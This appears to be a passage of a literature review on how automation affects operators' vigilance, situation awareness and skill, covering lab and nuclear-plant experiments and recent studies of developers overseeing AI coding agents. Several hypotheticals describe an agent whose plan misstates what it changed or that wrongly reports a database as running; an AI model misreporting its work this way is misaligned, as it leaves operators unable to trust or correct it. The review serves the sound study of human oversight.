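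This is less surprising because the students judged the diagnosis before they carried out the actions, and nothing about the actions gave them a reason to reconsider it. Typing out an agent's delete command might likewise make an operator question the number of days in it, but probably not the agent's explanation of why the disk was full. The students also found out about their mistake fairly soon because the alarm light stayed red after a wrong repair, whereas an operator gets no such signal after deleting the wrong logs.

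Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had looked at every reading needed to show that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the program was right. Students who caught the mistake slowed down sharply when the readings did not fit the diagnosis.

To find out what was going on, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students, all of whom used the approval program. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the student had just seen. Eleven students had accepted it:

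- Six had not looked at all the readings they needed.
- Four had looked at all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the program's diagnosis implied, when it was actually much too low.
- One had seen and remembered the contradictory readings, but could not clearly explain why he had accepted the diagnosis anyway.

Of the 77 students who caught the mistake, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked. Manzey and colleagues call this problem "looking-but-not-seeing". The evidence here comes from just those four students, though the first experiment also supports it. A record of which logs an operator opened before approving a command therefore can't prove that the operator took in their contents.

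Seeing the program fail affected students more than seeing a long run of correct diagnoses. Half of the 88 students saw the program give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail. Whether the program had been right 5 or 20 times in between made no significant difference. Students who saw the early failure gradually regained trust in the program but kept checking more thoroughly, looking at 97.4% of the necessary readings compared with 92.0% for the other students.

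Manzey and colleagues review earlier experiments with much the same task, in which the share of people who accepted a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75%. They also describe an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots a program that indicated whether ice was forming on the wings or the tail. Some versions also recommended a response. Wrong information led to worse decisions than having no program, and it did more harm when it came with a recommendation. The pilots carried out the response themselves with both versions, which also suggests that having a person carry out the action is a weak defence against bad advice.

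### A result that favoured approval

Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) used an earlier version of the life-support task in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* and found what looks like the opposite. They compared three programs. The first guided people through the search for the fault. The second diagnosed the fault and recommended recovery steps, which people carried out themselves. The third also carried out the recovery, unless the person vetoed it.

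In a tenth of the trials, the program failed completely and people had to find the fault without it. The time they took to identify faults increased more for those who had been carrying out the program's advice by hand, although Lorenz and colleagues had expected the most automated program to leave people worst prepared. After looking at which readings people had checked, the researchers concluded that those who did not have to carry out the recovery had used the time to study the fault.

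This is a serious argument for approval. Carrying out commands takes time and attention, so an operator might learn more about the ticket service by reading its logs while the agent restarts the web process. According to Lorenz and colleagues, this depends on a display that makes the relevant information easy to find.

Manzey and colleagues give two reasons why the result is hard to interpret. First, the program that carried out the recovery always waited for a fixed time so that people could veto it. They gained nothing by deciding quickly, so they could use the wait to check the diagnosis. People who carried out the recovery by hand had no such wait and were under different time pressure. Second, people improved a great deal with practice during the experiment, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the program from that of practice. In Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, where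 the program acted as soon as the student confirmed, the approval group spent less time checking than the diagnosis group.

The two experiments conflict less than they first appear to. Lorenz and colleagues' surprising result concerns how quickly people could identify a fault once the program had failed. Manzey and colleagues did not find that approval harmed that ability either. Their approval group did worse at controlling the system by hand, and they describe Lorenz and colleagues' results on returning to manual work as comparable to their own. If both are right, approval can leave people less practised at fixing a fault even when they can still identify it.

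### Four levels of automation in a simulated chemical plant

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, compared approval with both manual control and full delegation. They work at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, and were interested in how much automation new reactors should have. Their 16 participants were laboratory staff aged 19 to 63, four of whom had worked as process operators.

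The participants ran a simulated chemical plant that supplied two customers. They had to keep seven values in range, including tank levels, a water temperature and the strength of two mixtures. If a value went much too far out of range, the plant shut down and reset itself. Each person spent about ten hours on the experiment and could not start until they had run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a shutdown. They then used all four levels of automation on each of four days:

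- Under manual control, the person operated every valve, pump and heater.
- Under approval, the computer proposed a correction when a value began to drift, estimated how long the person had, and carried out the correction if the person pressed a button to confirm.
- Under *adaptable automation*, the person decided which of four sections of the plant to hand over to the computer and could change this at any time.
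- Under full delegation, the computer ran everything, and the person watched and stepped in if necessary.

Le Blanc and colleagues measured how many seconds at least one value was out of range in the minutes around two kinds of event. These were changes to a customer's order, which the automation could help with, and faults that always required the person to step in, such as a pump that began to slow down without warning.

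| Average seconds out of range | Manual | Approval | Adaptable | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute before a change of order | 5.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Minute during the change | 10.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Minute after the change | 8.0 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Minute after a fault | 5.8 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 16.7 |

More automation improved control in ordinary running but worsened it after a fault. Le Blanc and colleagues call this the fundamental trade-off of automation, which an earlier pooled analysis of 18 experiments also examined. After a fault, performance under approval was close to that under manual control and much better than under full delegation. This is more encouraging for approval than Endsley and Kiris's result. But participants could still operate the valves themselves under approval, which may have given them some of the benefit of human execution.

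Some of the difference after a fault may have little to do with awareness. A person running a faulty pump by hand only had to adjust its speed. If the computer was running the pump, the person first had to switch it to manual. Switching takes a couple of clicks, so it probably accounts for only a small part of the 11-second difference between manual control and full delegation.

Shutdowns after faults were about twice as frequent under full delegation (0.13 per fault) as under manual control or approval (0.06). The rate under adaptable automation was nearly as high, at 0.11. These averages depend heavily on one participant, who had 23 shutdowns in 29 faults, close to half of all shutdowns. Three participants had none. The report gives no significance tests for these comparisons.

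Control can be worse after faults and still be better overall. A 20-minute run had two changes of order and two faults. If the minute before a change is typical of ordinary running, and the effects of a fault last only a minute, the totals are about 131 seconds out of range under manual control, 69 under approval, 52 under adaptable automation and 47 under full delegation. Under full delegation, though, more than two-thirds of those seconds come after faults. Whether full delegation is preferable therefore depends on how much worse it is to lose control during a fault than to let a value drift during ordinary running. For the ticket service, this could mean weighing a few slow pages every day against an hour's outage once a year.

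### Awareness, preference and practice in the Idaho plant

Le Blanc and colleagues conclude that both situation awareness and performance were worse with more automation, but their evidence on awareness is thin. Three times in each run, the simulation froze and participants answered questions about which values were out of range and what had happened in the last three minutes. On recent events, the average score was 5.81 out of 6 under manual control and 5.73 under full delegation. On current values, the average was lowest under manual control, at 6.83 out of 7, compared with about 6.95 in the other conditions. But the question was harder under manual control because values were out of range more often, whereas the right answer is usually "nothing" when the plant is stable. With nearly everyone close to full marks, these questions could not have shown much difference.

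A flight experiment provides some evidence that keeping people involved in the last step helps them stay alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots performed separate tracking and monitoring tasks while a computer found and identified targets. They responded faster on the monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves than when the computer also released it. Because this compares execution with full delegation, it leaves open whether pressing a button to approve the release would have worked just as well.

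Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped that adaptable automation would avoid the trade-off by giving control almost as good as full delegation in ordinary running and almost as good as manual control after a fault. It did so in ordinary running, but after a fault the process was out of range for 11.9 seconds, compared with 7.0 under approval, and people's awareness scores were no better than under approval. In an earlier experiment with 101 psychology students, the laboratory had found no difference between adaptable automation and approval. The researchers thought that an hour of training per student might have been too little, and designed this second experiment partly to correct that.

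A likely explanation is that people handed over most of the plant. Their results in ordinary running were close to those of full delegation, and a person who has handed over a section has to take it back when something goes wrong there. People could also hand over a section only if the computer was already running the sections before it, which somewhat restricted their choice. Operators have a similar choice when they let an agent handle some tasks alone and make it ask before doing others. The Idaho result suggests that having this choice does not by itself keep them ready to take over.

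The participants nevertheless liked adaptable automation. They rated the plant as more stable and less complex when they used it, and said it left them the most spare attention. Their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between the four levels, although their measured performance differed greatly. Operators' impressions may therefore be a poor guide to which arrangement suits them.

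Participants got better at dealing with faults over the four days, even though they had all trained beforehand until they could run the plant. Averaged over the four levels of automation, the time out of range in the minute after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 9.8 on the second, 9.0 on the third and 8.1 on the fourth.

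## Whether the effect holds for experienced operators

Practice made the people running the Idaho plant better at dealing with faults. Licensed plant operators have years of practice, so automation might harm their performance less, or not at all, when they take over control. Researchers have debated this since at least 2018, but few experiments have tested professional operators.

### Eighteen experiments pooled

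Automation that gives people more help while it works may leave them worse off when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is the degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Most of the same researchers had tested the idea in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

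The experiments measured performance in different units, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by how well people did, then calculated the *rank correlation* between the two. This is +1 if people did better with every step up in automation, −1 if they did worse with every step, and about 0 if there was no pattern. In Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, for example, the diagnosis and advice groups tied at controlling the oxygen by hand, and the approval group did worse. The more automated group therefore did worse in two of the three comparisons and tied in the third, which gives a correlation of −0.82 after the usual adjustment for ties.

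| | Experiments | Better with more automation | No clear link | Worse with more automation | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a takeover | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |

The benefit while the automation works is fairly consistent, but the harm after a takeover appears in only five of nine experiments, and the result for situation awareness barely reached statistical significance. The method may understate both kinds of harm because it treats every statistically insignificant difference as a tie, and small experiments often miss real differences. The researchers also defined situation awareness broadly, counting both people's answers to questions about the system and mistakes such as following wrong advice, which people can make for other reasons.

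The analysis reports a correlation of −0.90 between automation and performance after a takeover, from a group of six experiments that compared machines that only gather and analyse information with machines that also choose or carry out an action. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable once the machine chooses for them. But only two of the six experiments, both by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, measured performance after a takeover, and −0.90 is roughly the average of their results, −0.82 and −1.

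The −0.82 does not fit the conclusion very well either. In the life-support experiment, participants took over less effectively when the program both chose and carried out the repair, but not when it only chose the repair.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the pooled results hold for simple work but doubt that they apply to complex work. Only four of the 18 pooled experiments used anyone other than students. One tested airline pilots, one air traffic controllers, and two military personnel, in one case on a task outside their expertise. Of these four, only the experiment with controllers measured takeovers, and it found no clear link with the degree of automation. Three measured situation awareness, and none found a link. So every pooled experiment that found a loss of awareness or worse takeovers tested students.

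The two military experiments don't show that experts are immune. One had six participants and the other had three in each condition, so both could easily have missed a real effect. Experienced airline pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study did lose track of the automation's modes.

Experiments on students may be a reasonable guide to how experienced operators perform. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments in which novices carried out common control-room tasks, then tested formerly licensed operators in a realistic simulator. It reports that the later results supported the earlier ones. This evidence is limited, because carrying out common tasks differs from taking over from a machine.

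### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect using data from an experiment that the Halden laboratory in Norway ran in 2002. Eight licensed crews each worked through four versions of a scenario in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. They did one version by hand, and in the other three a computer system took over increasing amounts of a written procedure.

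The procedure was a routine test of the plant's pressure relief valves. It took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 small valves that control the larger relief valves. One of the small valves always failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a backup called a block valve. Then something else went wrong, such as a leak or a stopped pump, and later the reactor shut itself down. Each time, the plant needed its relief valves again, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

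The degree of automation did not significantly affect how fast or how well the crews responded, or their workload. Crews did better on the researchers' measure of situation awareness with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes two related experiments. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness or on performance after a failure. Most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone rather than in crews.

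In the other experiment, from 2009, automation took a whole plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, video and interviews for moments when operators had lost track of the plant. They narrowed these down to 17 probable cases, asked specialists to examine them, and concluded that the expected losses of performance had not occurred. The test was demanding because the operators had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant, but the researchers did not compare automated operation with manual work.

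### Whether the automation failed

Wickens and colleagues object that the 2020 paper did not test a takeover, because the computer system kept working when the valve failed. They would expect a working system to help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and a system that does more might help more. A proper test would make the system stop, suggest a wrong step or fail to report something important.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the stuck valve did stop the automation. The next step of the procedure required the valve to be closed, so the system could not go on. They developed the point in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which argues that researchers define failure either so narrowly or so broadly that their predictions explain little. The narrow definition covers only a sudden loss of the automatic function, while the broad one covers anything the automation does that people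 did not expect. They divide the failures between these extremes into three kinds, all of which could happen to the agent that looks after the ticket service:

- In an elementary failure, the automation itself stops working, as when the agent loses its connection.
- In a systemic failure, the automation works as designed but something it depends on does not. For example, a faulty monitor might tell the agent that the disk has plenty of room.
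- In an interaction breakdown, the operator cannot tell what the automation is doing or will do, as when the agent follows a standing instruction that the operator has forgotten.

The stuck valve was a systemic failure. Operators have to deal with all three kinds of failure. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that what matters to operators is losing the automation's support, whatever the cause. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke would go further and study failures in the whole system of people and machines.

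Jamieson and Skraaning are right that a test limited to elementary failures would leave out much of what goes wrong in practice, but the kind of failure affects how hard it is to take over. The Halden crews still had a working computer system and could presumably see which step it had stopped at. An operator whose agent stops and reports that it can't restart the database is in a similar position. If the agent disappears halfway through a job, or wrongly reports that the database is running, the operator has much less information, and the Halden result is little evidence of how well an expert would cope.

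The two researchers have classified the result inconsistently. A table in their 2018 paper lists it under routine performance, whereas the 2020 paper counts it as performance after a failure. The 2020 paper also had no separate measure of routine performance. Wickens and colleagues point out that this prevented a comparison between how much automation helped the crews in routine operation and how much it hurt them after a fault.

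### What the crews knew

To measure situation awareness, the Halden researchers asked operators after each scenario how important various readings had been, and compared their answers with those of specialists. Wickens and colleagues argue that these questions measured the operators' mental model of the plant more than their situation awareness. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators who understand the plant well could also answer correctly without having followed what happened.

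The questions can't have tested only general knowledge of the plant, because the same crews worked under all four degrees of automation and their scores should then have stayed about the same. Jamieson and Skraaning also note that the questions had picked up differences between scenarios in another experiment, and that the 2014 analysis had itself accepted indirect signs of awareness. Still, the operators answered after the scenario had ended, when they might have worked out what they had missed earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what they knew when the valve stuck.

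Tao found the opposite in another nuclear experiment, which compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of emergency procedures. Performance improved and workload fell with more automation, but situation awareness fell too. Both results could be right, since handling an emergency differs from running a routine test, but together they give no reason to expect automation to raise experts' awareness in general.

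With more automation, the Halden operators reported more of the difficulties of being out of the loop and rated their cooperation with the system as worse. These differences were statistically clearer than the difference in awareness scores. Wickens and colleagues think the 2020 paper gave the ratings too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the operators might have been unused to the system or disliked it. The Idaho participants' ratings of their own performance were also a poor guide to how they had done. But the Halden ratings are compatible with the performance results, because experienced operators who realise that they have lost track may look more carefully and so perform as well as before.

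Eight crews is a small sample from which to conclude that automation has no effect. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. When they added data from two more scenarios, they again found no effect on response time or performance. They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect, which makes it less likely that they missed one by chance. That estimate depends on the size of the effect they assumed, though, and they could still have missed a smaller one.

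Another problem, which more data of the same kind would not solve, is that every scenario included a stuck valve. After the first, the crews had good reason to watch for the next and might have been more alert than usual. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students became much more careful after seeing the program fail once. However, Jamieson and Skraaning report that the crews did not simply learn the solution. Some never closed the block valve, and others closed it in one scenario but were slow to do so in the next. Even so, the experiment can't show how a crew would respond to its first failure in years.

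### Signallers who take back part of the work

Railway signallers decide which route each train takes through their area. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, tested six of them, each with at least five years' experience in a large London signal box. The simulator reproduced an area and a timetable that they worked with every day, and they used three degrees of automation that were already common on British railways:

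- At the lowest, the signaller set every route by hand.
- At the middle level, the signaller could set up fixed paths, and trains that reached the start of one followed it automatically.
- At the highest, a program set routes from the timetable and decided which train should go first when two needed the same track.

Halfway through each half-hour session, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The route-setting program could not reliably handle this, so the signallers had to direct trains around the closure themselves. The program continued to run trains elsewhere.

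| | By hand | Fixed paths | Route-setting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the whole session | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Workload before the closure, on a scale of 1 to 9 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Average time spent sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes | 22 seconds | 3.9 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The signallers did best with the program, and even after the closure they found the work easier with it than by hand. But their workload rose most steeply when they had been using the program. Balfe and colleagues suggest that part of this increase came from the effort of catching up with what was happening on the track. This remains a guess, because they had no reliable way to measure signallers' situation awareness; nobody had developed one. The simulator also gave only one score for the whole session, so the signallers may have done worse with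 the program after the closure and made up for it with better results before.

The takeover was also fairly easy, because a researcher told the signallers about the closure and they took back only the trains it affected. The experiment shows that experts can take over in these conditions without losing the overall benefit of automation, but it did not test what would happen if the program failed without warning and left them with every train.

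The signallers also knew the program's weaknesses from experience. They often used reminders, electronic markers that prevent anyone from setting a route over a piece of track. Reminders are officially for safety, but signallers also use them to stop the program from sending trains where they don't want them. In the experiment, signallers spent about 14 seconds per quarter-hour placing reminders when the program was on, compared with two or three seconds at the lower levels of automation.

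### What experience gives an administrator

None of these experts were systems administrators. The Halden crews and the London signallers were at their desks the whole time, with displays that showed what the automation was doing, whereas an administrator may delegate a job and not think about it again until something breaks days later. The Halden system also followed a written procedure, which makes it more like a familiar script than an agent. Even an administrator with 20 years' experience can't know that the agent raised the connection limit on machine A but not on machine B unless they saw the change, read about it or checked.

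Experience helps people decide what to check. An experienced administrator and a novice who are about to move customers to machine B may both be unaware that it still has the old limit of 100. They have the same gap in their situation awareness, but the experienced administrator's mental model includes the fact that two copies of a settings file often come to differ, so they would probably compare the copies first. The novice might learn about the limit only when customers cannot connect.

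However, checking the system's state takes time, and operators must do it in addition to dealing with the failure. The signallers' workload ratings doubled when they had to take back only part of the work, even though the system's current state was already on their screens. An administrator, by contrast, may have to run a separate command for each thing they want to know.

An administrator may also know the system well but not the agent. The signallers knew how the route-setting program behaved and blocked it before it could cause trouble. An administrator who knew the agent that well would first suspend its standing instruction to restart machine A's web process, then stop the process. The administrator's knowledge may not last as long as the signallers', because a model update can change how the same agent behaves, as Lou and colleagues point out.

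Operators can spend years in a job without getting much practice at doing the work by hand. The experiments required the Halden crews and the signallers to work both by hand and with automation, and they were able to do both. An administrator who has let an agent run most commands since their first week could have ten years' experience and still have restarted a database themselves only a few times. The student experiments may predict how well that person takes over from the agent better than the expert experiments do.

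## What studies of developers and operations engineers show

Like the ticket service's operator, a developer who uses a coding agent describes a job in ordinary language, turns to something else and comes back to a result. Since 2025, researchers have interviewed such developers, recorded their screens and tested afterwards what they knew about their code. Most of this research is about writing software, with very little on keeping it running.

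### How developers check an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Twelve of the developers used agents every day, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years.

Developers set limits and made plans before work began. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, another constantly improved a file of standing instructions, and a third used the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split the job into pieces small enough to test separately.

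Most developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the rest only glanced at it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a job taking unusually long. The researchers think the developers monitored so little because the tasks were small and finished quickly, so developers who give agents longer jobs may behave differently.

Developers did most of their checking after the agent had made its changes. They read the changes file by file, ran tests or had another AI model review them. How carefully they checked depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line that went into a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

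Developers found agents' code hard to review because they hadn't written it and knew it only superficially. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent quite a while working out how the code worked. Agents also write a lot of code to review. When a developer asks for a correction, the agent may change other things too, so the developer has to review everything again.

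To save time, the developers took four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's changes and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know, especially if a second agent agreed with it.

The agent's plan and a test that the website loads could both easily mislead the operator of the ticket service. If the agent planned to raise the connection limit on both machines but only changed machine A, an operator who relies on the plan will be wrong about machine B. The test would pass on Monday even though detailed logging is still filling the disk.

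Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and interviews only show what people say they do. But an experiment supports the concern about tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that made the automatic checks fail, but they often missed mistakes that passed the checks, and were still confident in the code. In an earlier interview for the same project, one user of coding agents said "you do not care what commands or outputs the AI is giving" if the result is right.

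*Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Twelve worried that their understanding of their own code was eroding, almost as many as the 13 who worried about subtle bugs.

### Code, skill and the live system

"Understanding" can mean several things here, and evidence about one is often taken as evidence about the others. Understanding code means knowing what a program does and why, and it is part of an operator's mental model. It is separate from skill and from knowledge of the live system's state, which is part of situation awareness. Someone could know every line of the ticket service's code and still be wrong about machine B, because both machines run the same code with different settings.

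### What developers know about code they did not write

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on three small programs. Each person wrote one program by hand and another with an AI chatbot, and only read a description of what the third should do. The researchers then put four or five errors into each program and, without warning, asked participants to find them, timing how long they took.

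| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| 95% confidence interval | 27.0 to 39.3 | 34.4 to 50.1 | 72.2 to 105.2 |
| Found errors that people said they spotted from memory | 59% | 34% | Not applicable |

People knew the code they had written with AI less well than code they had written without it, but much better than a stranger's. They took 22% less time per error in code written without AI than in code written with it, though the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 38%.

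In this experiment, AI saved people about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the time they spent looking for errors. But each program was very short, and people were tested soon after writing it. They had also used a chatbot, so they had to explain the task, judge the answer and fit the code into the program themselves. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. An operator who reads a one-line report from an agent has done even less of the work, and may know the result about as well as the people in the last column knew the unseen program.

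In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The other half had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code and could see only the snippets included in the questions.

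| Question | Average score with the agent | Average score with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

The students who used the agent were not much better at recognising their own code than the 50% expected from guessing. That may not matter much in practice. Not knowing what a piece of code is for is more serious, and on that measure the difference was 23 percentage points.

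But the two groups were equally good at predicting what a change would do, which is probably what an operator most needs to know before making one. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves.

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add features to their game without the agent. Those who had used the agent understood their code less well but did about as well as the others. They scored 4 points higher overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. The researchers' statistical model suggests that two effects cancelled out: starting with better code raised the agent group's scores by about 18 points, while understanding it less lowered them by about 20. This explanation is less certain than the result because the experiment didn't vary code quality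 and understanding separately.

The same could be true of a takeover. An agent might leave the ticket service tidier than its operator would have, with matching settings on both machines and a comment explaining each one. The operator would know less about the system but find it easier to deal with.

Another experiment found no clear loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. The students added one feature by hand and then another with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the work in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 tests out of 13, compared with 4.2 by hand. They scored 48% on questions about the application after using Copilot and 52% after working by hand, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

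With only 15 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of understanding. All of them worked by hand before using Copilot, so they already knew the application, which could have hidden some harm. Students who understood the code better went back to look at it after writing or accepting something 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others. Looking back may have helped them understand the code, or better programmers may check more.

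### Watching the agent work

Records of agent sessions can show what people do while an agent is working. Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 Claude Code sessions was much larger than any of these experiments, but it could not show what people knew afterwards. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) studied only ten developers, but it combined screen recordings and 380 of their prompts with a test of what they could explain.

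The developers averaged 6.5 years of professional experience. They used a Copilot agent to add features to an application of about 67,000 lines of code that none of them had seen before. The researchers counted how many of 136 automated tests each developer's work passed, and graded the developers' explanations of what they had done and how their solutions worked.

Success and understanding went together for eight of the ten developers. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding, saying, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31 tests but explained their work well. The developers who most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time running tests themselves.

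The five developers who understood their work best spent about 27% of the session watching the agent read files, edit code and run commands, compared with about 11% for the other five. Four of the five who understood best hardly opened the code themselves. These results are from only ten people, and watching may not be what made the difference. But they fit the memory experiments that Steffens and colleagues reviewed, in which people who watched every step often remembered as much as those who did the work. If that holds for operators, watching an agent run commands might keep them informed even if they don't type any themselves.

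Developers can also understand code they neither wrote nor watched being written. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that some developers understood an agent's code because it followed conventions they already knew. Similarly, if the agent always keeps the settings the same on the ticket service's two machines, the operator knows machine B's limit without checking. But according to the study, this only works when the agent has followed the convention. If it makes an exception once, the operator will be wrong about the limit while feeling sure of it.

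### Learning a skill with AI help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment in this area, run by Anthropic. The researchers recruited 52 developers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, which none of them had used before. They randomly gave half of the developers an AI chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

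PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The difference is fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations, but with 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. Using AI did not make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions.

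The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, so they probably learned from the practice. Similarly, in Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, students who let the program carry out repairs did not get better at controlling the oxygen by hand.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

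- Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65%, almost the same as the group without AI.
- Four had the assistant write everything and pasted in the result. They were the fastest, and averaged 39%.
- Four kept asking the assistant to find and fix their errors. They were the slowest, and averaged only 24%.
- Two had the assistant write the code and then asked questions until they understood it. They averaged 86%.

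The remaining participants mixed these approaches. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the most curious may have done well however they used it. Still, two people who let AI write the code learned a lot, which is encouraging. An operator who lets an agent fix a problem and then asks what was wrong might learn more than one who pastes every error message back to the agent.

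Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than the chat assistant in their trial, because people don't have to think as much about what to ask. The trial can't test this. It also can't show whether the effect lasts, since participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. It measured how well people learned something new, not how much they forgot of what they already knew, so the result is more relevant to an administrator learning to run an unfamiliar database than to one who has run the same database for 20 years.

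Records of people's work over several years could show whether their skills decline. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined practice records from Codeforces, a programming-contest website, and found that newer groups of users practise differently from earlier ones in a way that is consistent with AI use. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that AI caused the change.

### Routine work as preparation for incidents

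The studies so far are about code. Brent Chapman, an incident management consultant, made a similar argument about operations in a June 2026 article for Great Circle, Chapman's consulting practice. Chapman argued that engineers used to learn how their systems behaved by deploying, adjusting and troubleshooting them. If AI takes over this work, engineers will know less about those systems when an incident starts, even if they don't use AI during the incident.

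Chapman's main example is older than AI agents. An auto-scaler is a program that starts extra copies of a web server when a site is busy and removes them when it isn't. It works so well that engineers stop thinking about it. But it can fail like this:

1. The auto-scaler starts too many new copies at once.
2. Each copy connects to the database and requests the data it needs to get started.
3. The database can't keep up, so the copies run out of time and shut down before they have served anyone.
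4. The auto-scaler starts more copies to replace them, and the cycle repeats.

Adding servers makes things worse here, although it normally helps a busy site. To see this, the engineers need to understand how scaling affects the database, something nobody has dealt with in their daily work since the auto-scaler took over. If the ticket service had an auto-scaler, an operator who had recently raised the connection limit by hand might think of the database sooner than one who had let the agent do it.

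This is a practitioner's judgement, and Chapman gives no data for it. Chapman sells help with incident management, and so has a commercial reason to think that companies need it. The argument combines three claims about what engineers lose, and each could be true without the others. The auto-scaler example is about a mental model that has faded. Chapman also describes an engineer who would have noticed that something was wrong because they had worked on the same service the week before, which is about knowing the service's current state. The concern that engineers who rarely troubleshoot get worse at it is about skill.

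There is some independent evidence that knowledge matters in incidents. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) cites research in which gaps in operational knowledge were a leading cause of slow repairs. It also cites a report from Google that a good playbook, meaning written instructions for handling a failure, makes repairs about three times faster. So engineers don't have to memorize all of this knowledge. A page on the auto-scaler's failure cycle might help them as much as years of scaling by hand.

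The paper also observes that current operations agents start each incident with no memory of earlier ones. If an operator has left the routine work to such an agent, neither of them may remember what the agent did last week.

### What happens to incidents when engineers use AI

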